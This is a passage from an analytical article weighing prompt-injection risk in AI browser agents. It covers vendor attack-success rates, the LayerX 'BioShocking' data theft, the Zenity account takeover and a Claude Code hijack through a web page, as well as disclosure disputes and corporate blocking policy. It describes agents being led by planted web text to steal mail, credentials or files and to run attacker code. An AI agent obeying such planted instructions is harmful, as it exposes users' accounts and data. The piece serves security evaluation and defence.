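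Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The argument holds for a company's private agent but only partly for a browser agent that anyone can install. Zenity's researchers practised on their own accounts until their text worked, and the victim needed to see only the final version. They still had to guess what the victim would ask the agent to do and where the victim would be logged in.

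Users of one product are also exposed to the same weaknesses. If an attacker finds text that works on the current version, it may work against a large share of that week's users. The harm would then come in bursts, which an average rate doesn't show.

### Who chooses the tests

LayerX sells a browser security platform, and Akamai has announced that it is buying the company. LayerX's website advertises the platform beside its research, including Noa (2026), *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft*. Eyal Arazi, who presents the attack in Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking*, works in product marketing at LayerX. The advice in LayerX's own account doesn't require its products, but the firm may have reported its results selectively, since an attack that worked on all six products makes a better headline than one that worked on only some. LayerX doesn't say whether it also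 tried Gemini in Chrome or Copilot in Edge, or whether any product resisted.

Developers have the opposite interest. Anthropic chooses which environments, safeguards and models to report, and when to stop using a test. The Opus 5 card no longer includes an older Gray Swan benchmark, because Claude models had been near the maximum score for several releases. It is sensible to drop a test that no longer distinguishes between models, but doing so makes progress harder to track. Earlier cards also included a live contest in which outsiders attacked the newest model for rewards. Anthropic was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it released the model.

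Even so, Anthropic's figures deserve some trust, because many of them are embarrassing to the company. It published a 31.5% attack success rate against a model it was selling, and VentureBeat put the figure in a headline. Google published nothing comparable and got no such headline. This kind of coverage discourages developers from being open, and the company with the worst published figure doesn't necessarily have the worst product.

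Commercial pressure may also affect the browsers themselves. Roesner told the University of Washington that companies are releasing them because of competition, while how to make them safe is still an open question.

Small products get the least scrutiny. LayerX's test included Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, but their developers didn't respond, and their users have neither a measured rate nor a confirmed fix. If no researcher has tested a browser, its lack of reported flaws is not evidence that it is safe.

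Counting vulnerabilities won't settle the matter either, because researchers and developers disagree about what counts as one. Anthropic ruled Zenity's account takeover ineligible for its disclosure programme. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports a similar dispute over Anthropic's coding agent. A researcher got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and Anthropic said the behaviour was as designed. If a developer expects that its agent can be misled, attacks that mislead it won't appear in the developer's list of fixed flaws, however often they succeed, so a short list may reflect a narrow definition of a vulnerability.

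### From demonstrations to actual harm

Researchers staged the thefts from Gmail, GitHub and 1Password in these studies as demonstrations, so they don't show how many real users have lost anything. Secondary sources can blur this difference. *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes the harm as "direct and realized" in text marked as AI-generated, although LayerX had taken only its own test file. The entry also credits the technique jointly to the University of Washington, whose researchers had done a separate study. Such entries reflect press coverage, so counting them wouldn't show how often people suffer harm.

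Better evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who confirmed injections on 58,036 pages, showing that people do plant instructions on live websites. But an injection might be aimed at a different kind of software, or be meant to get something trivial, such as a favourable review. It might also fail, as nearly all did when the researchers replayed them unchanged.

Estimating the danger to an ordinary user requires combining the share of pages that carry an attack, the chance that the attack works on the user's agent with its safeguards on, and the harm it could then do. Researchers have measured the chance of success for a few products and demonstrated the possible harm on many. The share of pages that carry an attack depends on which sites the agent visits and how much attackers can earn. That share could change quickly if agents become common enough to be worth attacking, so a year with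 few attacks wouldn't prove much about the next one.

### Whether to block them

In December 2025 Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, recommended blocking AI browsers. The strongest argument for this is that a block keeps the browsers out entirely, so a company can act without knowing how often attacks succeed. Most of these products have no published success rate. One successful attack on an agent in a finance department could expose a mailbox full of contracts. Even Anthropic, which benefits when more people use its extension, advises against using it with sensitive work accounts.

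One argument against banning AI browsers is that the category is hard to define. A list of banned browsers would miss Gemini's agent, which is part of a browser that many companies already used, and Claude in Chrome, which is an extension. A broad ban would also treat Firefox's much more limited AI Mode like an agent that can act in every logged-in account. And some employees would probably keep using agents on their own computers, signed in to work services, where the company can't control the settings.

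The advice is also almost a year old. Since then, Anthropic's measured rates have fallen sharply, Perplexity has blocked its agent from opening local files, and Google has added more checks to Chrome. But nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed its best figures, and researchers got around Perplexity's block more than once. On this evidence, a company has good reason to keep agents away from email, finance and administrator accounts, but much less reason to forbid an agent that runs in a separate browser profile without those logins, where a successful attacker would find little to steal.
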